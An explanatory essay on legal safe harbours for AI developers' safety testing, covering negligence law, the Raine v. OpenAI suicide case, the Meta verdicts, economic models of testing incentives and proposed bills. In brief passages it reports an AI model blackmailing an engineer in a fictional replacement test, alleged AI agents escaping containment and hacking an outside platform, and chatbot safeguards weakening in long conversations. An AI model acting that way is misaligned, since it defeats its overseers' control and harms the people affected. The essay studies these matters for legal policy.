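# Legal safe harbours for AI developers' own safety research

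## How a developer's safety tests become evidence against it

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a party from a stated consequence if that party meets stated conditions. Under American copyright law, for example, a website owes no damages for infringing material its users post if it removes the material after a complaint and meets some further conditions. Lawyers and policymakers have also proposed safe harbours for AI developers, the companies that train AI models and release or use them. The proposals differ considerably in form, but they share the aim that a developer should not lose a lawsuit because it tested its models honestly, assessed the risks and let its staff raise warnings.

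Much safety research is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously to find its flaws. Red-teamers write down what they find. If the model later injures someone in the way a tester described, the tester's notes may be the best proof that the developer knew of the danger, and those notes would not exist if the developer had never run the test.

In the United States, where most of the proposals and lawsuits are, the central body of law is negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence as the main legal foundation for suits over general-purpose AI models because it is flexible enough for a technology with so many uses. A plaintiff, the person who sues, must show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused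 an injury by doing so. Foreseeability, which asks whether a reasonable developer would have expected the kind of harm that happened, bears on all three elements. Plaintiffs usually add product liability claims, which can succeed by showing a defective design, without proof of carelessness. A jury may also award punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

### From the test log to the jury

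Suppose a red-teamer holds long conversations with an unreleased chatbot. In short exchanges the model refuses requests for self-harm advice, but after a hundred messages it sometimes gives in. The tester saves the transcripts in a log, with the date, the version of the model and the share of attempts that failed. (The example is invented, though it resembles what one family alleges in a real case described below.)

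The log mainly helps to prove foreseeability. Its date shows that the developer made the finding before the injury, and its detail shows what kind of harm the finding concerned. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT in favour of a related state case. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he reasoned partly that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendants knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. A log about self-harm would therefore be weaker evidence for a plaintiff whom a chatbot user had attacked.

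An analyst then turns the log into an internal report for managers that rates the severity of the flaw, suggests a repair and perhaps recommends delaying the launch. The plaintiff can use this report to show who knew about the flaw and when. In California, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. This is close to recklessness, which means going ahead despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk. A company generally owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct, approved it or knowingly let it happen, so who received the report can matter as much as what it says.

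Managers then decide whether to release the model, and this decision is where a plaintiff looks for breach. American judges often explain the standard with a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Write B for the burden of a precaution, P for the probability of harm without it and L for the size of the loss. Leaving the precaution out is careless if

B < P × L.

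An internal report can supply the probability of harm, its severity and the cost of preventing it. If the company's analysts expect ten serious injuries without the repair, at a cost of $5 million each, and its engineers price an effective repair at $1 million, the comparison is $1 million against $50 million. Juries rarely do this calculation, but hearing that the company had a cheap repair available and launched without it has much the same effect. The failure rate in the log is not the probability of harm, however. A model that fails in 5% of hostile tests may hurt very few ordinary users, or a great many if millions of people use it the way the tester did.

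After an injury, the plaintiff's lawyers start with what is public. They get the developer's internal records in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents, even ones the jury will never see. The main exception is privilege, a right to withhold information from the court and the other side. Some companies try to make their tests privileged by having lawyers commission them.

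A judge or jury may consider the log only if it is admissible. The rule against hearsay, which keeps out many second-hand statements, does not stop a plaintiff from using a company's own statements against it. A judge can still exclude a document if its power to inflame the jury far outweighs its value as proof. Most civil cases settle before that point, so the practical effect of a damaging document is often to raise the settlement amount. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) describes the March 2026 verdicts against social media companies, which give developers reason to take the prospect of a jury seriously.

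The test log is weakest as evidence of causation. It shows that the model can fail in a certain way, but the plaintiff must still show that it failed that way in this case and that the failure led to the injury. The record of the victim's own conversations is stronger evidence of this than any laboratory test. Test results do help a plaintiff who argues that the developer should have tested more, because a later test that exposes the flaw suggests that an earlier one would have exposed it too.

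A developer can use all of these records to defend itself, and without them it has to ask the jury to trust that it was careful. A log of thousands of failed attacks supports the argument that nobody could reasonably have expected the one that worked. A report of a flaw, followed by a repair and a retest, is about as good evidence of reasonable care as a company can offer. Even a decision to launch with a known flaw may look defensible if the minutes show that managers weighed it, limited the release and monitored for problems.

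Records would matter less if courts adopted a change that Ramakrishnan recommends. When a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, he would let the plaintiff reach the jury without further evidence of breach. The family in the next case might then not need to know what happened inside the company to get a trial, but it would still want to know when seeking punitive damages.

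### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims, including negligence, strict product liability and wrongful death. His parents have since amended the complaint.

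Much of the Raines' case concerns testing that they allege OpenAI did not do. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May, and he moved the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to 13 May. The family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet that date, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. The Raines made these allegations without OpenAI's internal files, relying on press reports and public remarks by current and former staff. One employee said that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether launching was safe.

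The allegation that OpenAI shortened its testing supports the claim of breach, because the family argues that a reasonable company would have tested comprehensively before going to market. The alleged objections from safety staff help show that the company knew of the risks. The claim that Altman overruled those staff matters for punitive damages because he is an officer of the company. The Raines also sue up to ten unnamed employees who, they allege, approved the shortened testing, overrode advice to delay or gave suicide prevention too low a priority. The family would need discovery to learn these employees' names.

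The family then cites tests that OpenAI did run and publish. In August 2025 the company released the system card for GPT-5, which describes the model and its safety results. According to the *First Amended Complaint*'s reading of the card, GPT-4o had scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers sent one harmful question at a time, but only 73.5% when OpenAI retested it in conversations of several turns. The Raines argue that OpenAI had built a product for long conversations and tested it almost entirely with isolated questions.

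The retest is strong evidence of breach because it suggests that a more realistic test was feasible and would have found problems. It is weaker evidence of knowledge, because OpenAI published it four months after Adam's death, and a result from the summer of 2025 does not by itself show what anyone at the company knew in the spring. The two scores are also comparable only if the questions were equally hard, which an expert for OpenAI could dispute.

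To fill the gap, the family cites a blog post that OpenAI published on the day they first sued. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had learned "over time" that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. The Raines conclude that OpenAI either found the weakness in its shortened tests and released the model anyway, or learned of it in the months after the launch. But some of those months came after Adam died. Dated internal logs could settle when OpenAI learned of the weakness, in either side's favour, and OpenAI may have as much interest in them as the family does.

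The case also includes records from after the launch. OpenAI's moderation software scored Adam's messages as he wrote them and, the family alleges, flagged 377 for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The Raines cite these flags and the safety team's warnings as proof of "actual knowledge". It is debatable whether a company knows what its software has flagged if no employee has read it. The family even uses a favourable test result against OpenAI. The company had advertised that the software could detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, and the Raines argue that, with such an accurate detector, it had little excuse for not stopping the conversations.

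OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025, telling the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to the NBC News story *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company offers its testing as evidence that it took care. But once a defendant relies on its tests, the other side will ask to see them, and judges are reluctant to let a party cite the good results while withholding the rest.

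According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. Both sides therefore relied on the same transcripts, the family on what the model said in the worst exchanges and the company on what it said in the others. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a federal statute that has largely protected online platforms from suits over what their users post.

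In late January 2026, a San Francisco judge joined Raine with about a dozen other suits against OpenAI so that one court could handle their shared discovery and legal questions, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). He paused the cases until the court assigned a trial judge, MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported. By 1 December 2026 the number of cases had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Raine still had no reported trial date and no ruling on whether OpenAI is liable.

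Coordinating the cases makes each internal document more consequential. The allegation about the one-week test appears again in the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which a mother filed in June over the death of her daughter. If discovery produces a memo about that week, lawyers in many of the other cases will want to use it too.

### The nonprofits' suit of November 2026

The Raines seek compensation for a death. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups made a broader request in the same court, asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press, 2026). They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order a business to stop unlawful practices. They allege five such practices, including deploying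 systems that pose catastrophic risks and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. They also call the conduct a public nuisance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its evidence from the defendants' own statements. It quotes Altman on the end of the world, and cites both the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs use these warnings as evidence against the defendants, writing that the defendants are right about the danger and know they have no reliable method of controlling their systems.

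One of the quoted documents is an amended registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic said on 10 November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and the complaint quoted that sentence two days later. The company's original filing contained more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about material risks, so Anthropic could not lawfully have stayed silent to avoid being quoted.

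Most of these statements would be weak evidence of negligence in a particular injury. A prediction about humanity does not show that a developer expected a given chatbot to fail a given user, and Judge Seeborg's remark about specific risks supports this distinction. The statements may carry more weight in a request for an injunction, because the court looks at what the defendants are doing now and may do next. The groups still need more than forecasts, and they also cite incidents. They begin by alleging that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped OpenAI's protected environments and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice.

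The suit is an awkward case for anyone designing a safe harbour. A rule covering internal test results would not protect speeches, published papers or investor filings. It might not help either to bar test results only as proof of past fault, since plaintiffs seeking an injunction can offer the same results as proof of a continuing danger. Bot Mutiny reported that, as of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

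### A different safe harbour with the same name

Readers who know the phrase "safe harbour" from AI policy probably know it in another sense, as protection for researchers outside the companies. Developers' terms of service often forbid what red-teamers do, such as coaxing a model into producing banned content, so an independent researcher who tries it may lose their account or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asks developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. Some companies have since adopted similar policies.

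A developer can create a safe harbour for outside researchers by promising not to sue them, because it gives up only its own claims. The safe harbour discussed here instead protects developers from people who say that a model injured them. Only a legislature or a court can create it, because a developer's own policy cannot take claims or evidence away from those people.

An outside researcher who reports a flaw to a developer puts the developer on notice, and the researcher's email can prove the developer's knowledge as well as any internal log. A policy that welcomes outside testing may therefore add to the evidence a developer would like to keep from a jury.

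### What a shield can block

Legal protection for a developer can block access to its safety test logs, bar their use as evidence, or remove liability itself.

Privilege lets the company withhold the red-teamer's log and the analyst's report, so the plaintiff has to build a case from the victim's conversations, published results, former employees willing to talk, and experts who retest the model if it is still available. In Raine, the family could still cite the public GPT-5 system card, but it could not find out whether an internal log from 2024 had recorded the same weakness.

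A use restriction lets the other side see a document but bars them from using it to prove a stated point, such as fault. The Raines' lawyers could use the log to decide which engineers to question and which versions of the model to examine, but they could not show it to the jury to prove that OpenAI was careless. A restriction limited to fault might still let them use the log to prove causation. One that also covered published tests would stop them from citing the fall from 100% to 73.5% to argue breach.

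Immunity, the strongest form of protection from liability, applies whatever the evidence shows, even if the plaintiff has a memo proving that the company knew of the danger. A weaker form is an affirmative defence, which the defendant must prove to escape liability. A statute might offer this defence to developers that tested to a set standard and repaired or reduced the dangers they found. To rely on it, a developer would have to bring its own logs, reports and launch decisions into court and show that it met those conditions.

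## Why liability can discourage a developer from testing

Every proposal for a safe harbour assumes that developers who expect a jury to see their findings will look for fewer dangers, or write down less about the ones they find. A developer has to decide whether to test before it knows the result, so it must weigh the chance of a clean record that would help its defence against the chance of a damaging one.

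### When it pays not to know

Economic theory suggests that liability can also encourage testing. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful, so it gains by finding out which injuries it can cheaply prevent. Steven Shavell analysed this incentive in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). According to the summary of his results in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (2014), strict liability leads potential injurers to gather the amount of information that is best for society, and then to take the right amount of care. Under negligence, the outcome depends on the details of the rule, including whether the court judges only the precautions or also the decision to learn about the risk. In another 1992 paper, Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued that negligence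 can even lead people to gather too much information, because those who meet the standard of care escape liability.

Models like these tend to leave out the difficulty of proving how careful a company was. Bajtelsmit and Thistle, for instance, assume that courts work perfectly and can verify after an accident exactly how much care the injurer took. In a real lawsuit, the victim often has to prove this from the company's own records, which can include test results. A test may therefore help the company prevent injuries but raise its expected payments for those that still happen. Liability discourages testing only if the higher payments outweigh the savings from prevention.

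Bajtelsmit and Thistle add insurance to the model. A company that has not tested its product can buy cover priced for the average risk, while a company that tests may learn that its product is dangerous and have to pay more. A risk-averse company can therefore be worse off with the information, even if the information is free. Shielding test results from use as evidence in court would not remove this reason to avoid testing, because it comes from the price of insurance.

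*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) compares a rule that makes companies disclose what they know about a product's risks with a rule that lets them choose. Compulsory disclosure is better for consumers given what companies already know, but companies find out more when they may keep quiet about bad results, so the voluntary rule could be better overall. The paper first derives this for companies that face no liability, so the result does not transfer directly to lawsuits. Still, discovery in a lawsuit works much like late compulsory disclosure, and shielding test results from it involves a similar trade-off, in which developers may learn more but other people hear less of what they learn.

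In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner explained how lawsuits can give manufacturers "immunity for ignorance". To sue, a worker who develops cancer decades after handling a chemical needs scientific research showing that the chemical can cause that kind of cancer. The manufacturer is usually the only party able to do the research in time, and if it has done none, the worker has no case.

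A manufacturer that does test faces what she calls a "penalty for knowledge". Some courts give a complete defence to companies whose testing was state of the art, but companies cannot rely on it. Plaintiffs typically choose where to sue, and not every state recognises the defence. Even where it exists, a jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short, and the plaintiff can then use any bad results against the company. Margaret Berger reached a similar conclusion in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997), which Ramakrishnan cites for the point that a company may rationally decide not to test and disclose.

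Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. That figure is consistent with her argument, but also with a simpler explanation, that companies skip tests because they cost money and customers do not reward them. She blamed failures in the market and in regulation as well as the courts, and noted that apparently nobody had studied how liability rules affect testing for slow-acting harms. Her *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2024) describes how companies have delayed or reduced their liability by controlling the research on their own products.

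Her argument applies mainly to harms that appear late and have many possible causes. Many of the injuries in current AI lawsuits are different. The Raines had their son's conversations with ChatGPT, so they did not need a study by OpenAI to link the chatbot to his death, though OpenAI disputes the link. Her argument would better fit a gradual effect on children who grow up talking to chatbots, which would be hard for any one family to prove without research on many users.

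### Why the problem may be worse for AI

Ramakrishnan applies the argument to AI developers. He grants that market pressure gives companies reasons not to look for dangers, because bad findings can hurt their reputation and attract scrutiny. Lawsuits add to that pressure, because a record of testing can show diligence but also expose the company to punitive damages.

Ramakrishnan thinks the incentives against testing may be stronger for AI because less regulation offsets them. Federal agencies can order recalls of cars and consumer products, and can require manufacturers to test chemicals. A company in those industries that avoids looking for dangers risks trouble with its regulator. His claim that AI development has no such regime is a little too strong, since recent California and New York statutes, which he also cites, require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety protocols.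 But those statutes concern catastrophic harm, so they do little to offset the incentive not to test for risks of injuries like the one alleged in Raine.

Skipped tests may also be a greater loss in AI than in other fields. A few companies have much of the expertise and most of the access to the newest models. Some of the worst possible dangers, such as a model that evades human control or helps someone make a biological weapon, are still poorly understood, and few people outside these companies can investigate them. Ramakrishnan sees no good reason to expect developers to be much more selfless than other makers of dangerous products, though he does not assume that they care only about money.

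Ramakrishnan gives several reasons to doubt that strict liability, the solution Shavell's result seems to offer, would stop the law from discouraging tests. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness. A developer would owe compensation whatever it knew, so its test logs might matter much less. However, proof that it knew of a danger would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish both, but he considers that a serious drawback, because compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

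Under strict liability, victims would still have to prove that the model caused their injury, but not that the developer was at fault, so evidence of causation becomes more dangerous to the developer. Ramakrishnan's example is a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to show which model it was. If the company had kept the model on its own servers, they might have been able to identify it from the usage logs. The company therefore has a legal reason to publish the weights, even though that is the riskier form of release. Under negligence, the risk that a jury would find this choice careless might deter the company, but strict liability removes that risk.

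The example concerns usage logs, but the same reasoning applies to a test showing that a model can help with cyberattacks. Shavell's model and Ramakrishnan's argument are compatible because strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn if courts can see what happened, but a weaker one if victims depend on the companies for proof. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law should require developers to investigate, whatever the liability rule.

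### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer thinks there is a 0.2 probability that its new model has a certain flaw. If the flaw exists, it will cause $100 million of expected harm without a repair and $40 million with one. A test that would reveal the flaw costs $1 million, and the repair costs $5 million. The developer pays for the harm with probability 0.3 if no record that it knew of the flaw reaches court, and with probability 0.9 if one does.

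If the developer does not test, its expected cost is 0.2 × 0.3 × $100 million, or $6 million. If it tests without a shield and repairs any flaw it finds, its expected cost is $1 million + 0.2 × ($5 million + 0.9 × $40 million), or $9.2 million. A shield that keeps the record out of court reduces the 0.9 to 0.3 and the expected cost to $4.4 million.

| Expected cost, in $ millions | Test | Repair | Payments to victims | Developer's total | Society's total |
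|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 20 |
| Test without a shield | 1 | 1 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Test with a shield | 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 10 |

The total cost to society is the harm plus the cost of testing and repair. It excludes the developer's payments to victims, which only shift the loss from them to the developer. Testing would halve this total, but without a shield the developer saves $3.2 million by not testing. The shield makes testing $1.6 million cheaper for the developer than not testing.

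Whether the developer tests depends heavily on how much a record of the results increases its chance of paying damages. If the record raised that chance from 30% to anything below 50%, the developer would test even without a legal shield. A record showing that the developer fixed the problem quickly might even lower the chance. Punitive damages would discourage testing, because a 50% chance of paying twice the harm has the same expected cost as a certainty of paying for it once.

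The disincentive also depends on how well the repair works. If the chance of paying is 0.9, the developer would test without a shield only if the repair left less than about $22 million of harm. The disincentive is therefore strongest for dangers that a developer can find but only partly repair. Many flaws in language models are like this, including safeguards that weaken in long conversations.

A court could get the same result without a shield by making developers that did not test more likely to have to pay. If a developer's chance of paying without a test were above 0.46 instead of 0.3, testing would be the cheaper choice. The Raines are asking for something like this when they argue that OpenAI breached its duty by shortening its testing.

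The example also assumes that the developer can afford to pay. Ramakrishnan points out that a company cannot lose more than it owns, however much harm it does. Suppose this developer owns $20 million and the two harm figures are fixed amounts. A successful lawsuit would take everything it owns with or without the repair, so the repair would save it nothing. Skipping the test would cost it $1.2 million on average, while testing would cost at least $2.2 million even with the shield. A shield may therefore do least to encourage testing for the catastrophic risks that worry many people who want more testing.

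### The Meta verdicts

The figures 0.3 and 0.9 are invented, and nobody can count the tests that companies decided not to run. The best recent evidence comes from social media companies, which hired researchers to study how their products affect users years before AI developers did.

On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety suit brought by the state's attorney general. The jury found Meta liable on all counts, including wilfully unfair and deceptive trade practices, according to TechRepublic's *Layoffs and Lawsuits Collide in Meta’s Worst Week Yet* (2026). The ABA Journal (2026) reported that a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent the next day and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child. Meta's share was $4.2 million, which included punitive damages.

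These sums were tiny beside Meta's $201 billion in annual sales (Fortune, 2026). A judge has since added $567 million to what Meta owes New Mexico and ordered the company to protect its youngest users (Law360, *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*). A developer's lawyers would find it harder to dismiss the $25 billion that a judge ordered Meta to pay the state in October, in a separate case, after a jury found that it had deceived Facebook users about privacy and content moderation (Scripps News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

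Internal research was important evidence in both March trials. Meta had argued that Section 230 protected it, but the courts let claims about product design and consumer protection go ahead. Those claims gave the plaintiffs discovery, and "discovery is where the cases were won", according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026). Jurors saw executives' emails, internal presentations and staff studies, according to TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*. In some surveys, a significant share of teenage Instagram users reported unwanted sexual advances. Another study, which Meta later halted, suggested that people who used Facebook less became less depressed and anxious.

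The research did particular damage because Meta had said something different in public. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, made this point in Jonathan Vanian's CNBC article *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (2026). A company that publishes its bad results is less exposed to a claim of deception, though a plaintiff can still use them to show negligence. Halting a study can also backfire, since a jury may take it as a sign that the company did not want to know.

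New Mexico also had evidence that did not come from Meta's own studies. Investigators created a profile for a fictitious 13-year-old girl, which soon received images and solicitations from child abusers, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). The center also credits its own researchers' work. Meta would therefore have faced a serious case even if it had never surveyed teenagers, and it is impossible to say how much its studies contributed to either verdict.

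Meta denied the allegations and said it would appeal both verdicts. In a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" and that the company remained confident in its record of protecting them. YouTube also planned to appeal, saying that the case was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube and that it was not a social media site.

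Boland, a former Meta employee, said that the company's internal research teams had once worked fairly independently but no longer seemed to. According to Vanian, Meta began clamping down on them after Frances Haugen, another former employee, became a prominent whistleblower in 2021. Haugen said the verdicts against Meta had confirmed her concerns, according to Michigan Public's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?* (2026).

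The timing makes this weak evidence that lawsuits reduce research. The clampdown began years before the verdicts and followed a leak. Meta may have feared journalists and Congress more than juries, and a rule about evidence in court would not have protected it from either of those. It may also have foreseen that the leaked documents would lead to lawsuits, in which case liability was part of the reason. Meta made large layoffs in the same period, so some research may have ended to save money. Telling these causes apart would require comparing Meta with similar companies that faced the same publicity but little risk of being sued.

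OpenAI and Anthropic have invested heavily in studying how their models affect users. Vanian wrote that AI companies must now ask whether to keep funding such research or suppress it. TechDefused quoted Kate Blocker, a researcher at the nonprofit Children and Screens, as saying that AI companies study how models behave but that there is "a significant gap" in research on how chatbots affect child development. Harm to child development would be slow, and Wagner's theory predicts too little testing for slow harms. But studies of child development take years and chatbots have only recently become widely used, so the gap might exist even if nobody could sue.

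Some lawyers drew the opposite lesson from the verdicts. In Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments*, a partner at the law firm Lowenstein Sandler said that social media platforms and generative AI companies need engineering work to back up their policies, and that a company with a safety programme should have metrics. A company that follows this advice will produce more records.

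### Warnings that nobody writes down

A developer can also investigate a danger and keep the findings out of writing. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, described this problem in 2023 as part of what he calls the "6D effect", short for a duty to due diligence from discoverable documentation of dangers. Once an employee has emailed a warning, the company will struggle to claim after an accident that it did not know. A single email can therefore push managers to investigate a risk they might have ignored. According to Casper, companies understand this too, and they discourage staff from discussing risks in documents a court could later see.

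The US Justice Department's antitrust case over Google's search business shows that the company managed its written record with lawsuits in mind. The department presented evidence that Google trained employees to hold sensitive discussions in chats that were automatically deleted after 24 hours. Google replied that the government had not lost any material information. The judge, Amit Mehta, criticised the company's practices in 2024 but did not penalise it for them. The case does not show that Google's safety researchers managed their records this way, and Casper's account does not measure how often AI developers do.

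Policies that discourage employees from putting safety concerns in writing can have innocent reasons. Engineers speculate, and a careless email about a danger that turns out not to exist may be expensive to explain in court. But these policies protect a company less than it may hope, because an employee who gave a warning in person can still testify about it. If the company deliberately destroyed records once it expected a lawsuit, a judge can also tell jurors to assume that those records would have hurt its case. Even if nobody sues, a tester who only mentions a flaw in a meeting leaves no written record for the engineers who work on the next model.

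Casper advises employees to insist on putting their warnings in writing. Managers act on emailed warnings because the emails could hurt the company in court, which creates a difficulty for supporters of a safe harbour. If a safe harbour kept such emails from juries, employees might write more of them, but managers might take each one less seriously.

### Reasons to test anyway

Developers have continued to publish unflattering results while being sued. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued OpenAI, the company published an estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That estimate could be very useful to plaintiffs in suicide cases. Earlier that year, Anthropic reported in a system card that Claude Opus 4, when told in a fictional scenario that it would be replaced, often tried to blackmail the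 engineer responsible.

OpenAI's estimate is the stronger evidence against the premise that liability discourages testing, because people were already suing over the harm it concerns, while nobody had a legal claim over the fictional blackmail. However, both companies chose what to publish, and a developer could release some bad results while avoiding the studies it fears most. The publications show that liability has not stopped developers from testing, but they cannot show how much more testing the companies would have done without the risk of liability.

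AI developers also rely on testing as a defence. In every case Ramakrishnan found over a model's dangerous behaviour, including Raine, the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions, and none said that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour. A company that had deliberately avoided testing would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence law strengthens the position of a company's own lawyers, who can tell managers that following the best testing practices will give them some protection in court.

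Whether liability discourages testing depends largely on the kind of test. A broad programme of routine tests will mostly produce records that help the company defend itself in court. A study of one suspected danger is more likely to produce a damaging record, especially if the company already doubts that it can fix the flaw. A lawyer could reasonably recommend the routine programme and advise against the study.

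Companies would have reasons to test even if nobody could sue them. A dangerous failure drives away customers, and a business that buys access to a model will want to know how it behaves under attack. Ramakrishnan cites studies that found the reputational damage from a lawsuit deters misconduct more than the money the company has to pay. In the worked example, testing reduces the expected harm from $20 million to $8 million. If each dollar of harm also cost the developer 27 cents in lost business, it would have enough reason to test without a shield.

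Concern for reputation can discourage testing as well, because a bad result may leak even if no one is hurt. It encourages some tests more than others. A developer needs to know whether hackers can misuse its model, because its customers will ask. Few customers will ask for a five-year study of whether teenagers become dependent on chatbots, and a finding that they do may be most useful to plaintiffs' lawyers.

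## Rules that would keep test results out of court

The simplest safe harbour would leave negligence law unchanged and keep some evidence out of court. A developer that carelessly released a dangerous model would still owe damages, but the people suing it would have to prove carelessness without using its red-team logs, risk assessments or internal warnings.

### Few direct proposals

Hardly anyone has proposed such rules for AI, and there seems to be no bill, article or consultation response proposing that courts exclude all three kinds of document. The closest is the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June 2026. It would require developers of certain powerful models to report dangerous incidents and capabilities to the Secretary of Commerce, normally within seven days. In any civil, criminal or administrative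 case against the developer, the report "may not be received in evidence, subjected to discovery, or otherwise used". The same protection covers material "created for the sole purpose of preparing or submitting such a report".

The words "sole purpose" leave most safety testing outside the bill. Red-teamers attack a model before launch to find flaws, and the company would have kept a log of their work even if it never had to report anything, so a plaintiff could still demand that log. The bill also preserves any liability that a plaintiff can establish from information obtained independently of the report. It would mainly protect the account that the company writes for the government. That account would be valuable evidence for a plaintiff, because in it the company must state when it discovered the problem and any safeguard failure it knows of or suspects.

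Moran's bill also covers a narrow range of dangers, such as a model's attempts to evade human control or its ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. A finding that a chatbot gives self-harm advice in long conversations would probably not qualify unless the Secretary added it. The protection applies to cases against the developer, so it might not help an executive sued personally, as the Raines have sued Sam Altman. In July 2026, LegiScan's page for the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed one sponsor and no amendments.

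A broader bill from the same summer, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no such clause. It would exempt independent assessors' reports from freedom-of-information requests, but the largest developers would have to publish redacted versions and keep the full ones for at least five years. A plaintiff could quote the published version and ask for the rest in discovery.

The Commerce Department agency NTIA ran a consultation on AI accountability, and none of the responses on safe harbours quoted in its *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) asked for a rule of evidence either. According to NTIA, only a small minority of commenters addressed safe harbours. Some of them doubted that companies should have one, including Senator Dick Durbin, who warned against exempting developers from liability for harm. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group was more favourable and suggested "narrowly-scoped" protection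 for industry and researchers who take part in good-faith audits. NTIA itself expected audits and disclosures to help injured people bring claims, which would be harder if courts excluded that evidence.

Most academic proposals do not aim to keep test results out of court. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends conditional safe harbours for auditors and researchers who test in good faith. These would protect testers from being sued for testing, but an injured user could still cite their findings. Ramakrishnan, who thinks that liability discourages testing, suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to investigate, which would not protect the findings of those that do. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats AI systems' logs and internal risk scores as open to discovery, and compares the logs to the internal safety documents that courts have long admitted in product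 liability cases.

Developers may have little reason to ask for more protection. A company that lobbied to hide its safety tests from bereaved parents would attract bad publicity, and it can already try to protect some tests by having its lawyers direct them.

### Privilege or use restriction

To protect test results, a legislature would have to either keep them secret or limit what they can be used to prove. In the earlier hypothetical, a tester's log shows that a chatbot stops refusing requests for self-harm advice after a hundred messages. Suppose that a user has died and the family is suing.

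If the log is privileged, the developer can refuse to hand it over. It usually still has to tell the other side the document's author, recipients, date and subject, so the family may learn that somebody tested long conversations a month before launch, but not what happened. The family's expert can test the model if a copy survives, but won't know which prompts worked. The jury never sees the log unless the developer gives up the privilege. The developer can normally do this to use a favourable log, but judges may then make it hand over related documents too. A company can generally also assert a privilege against a regulator's subpoena.

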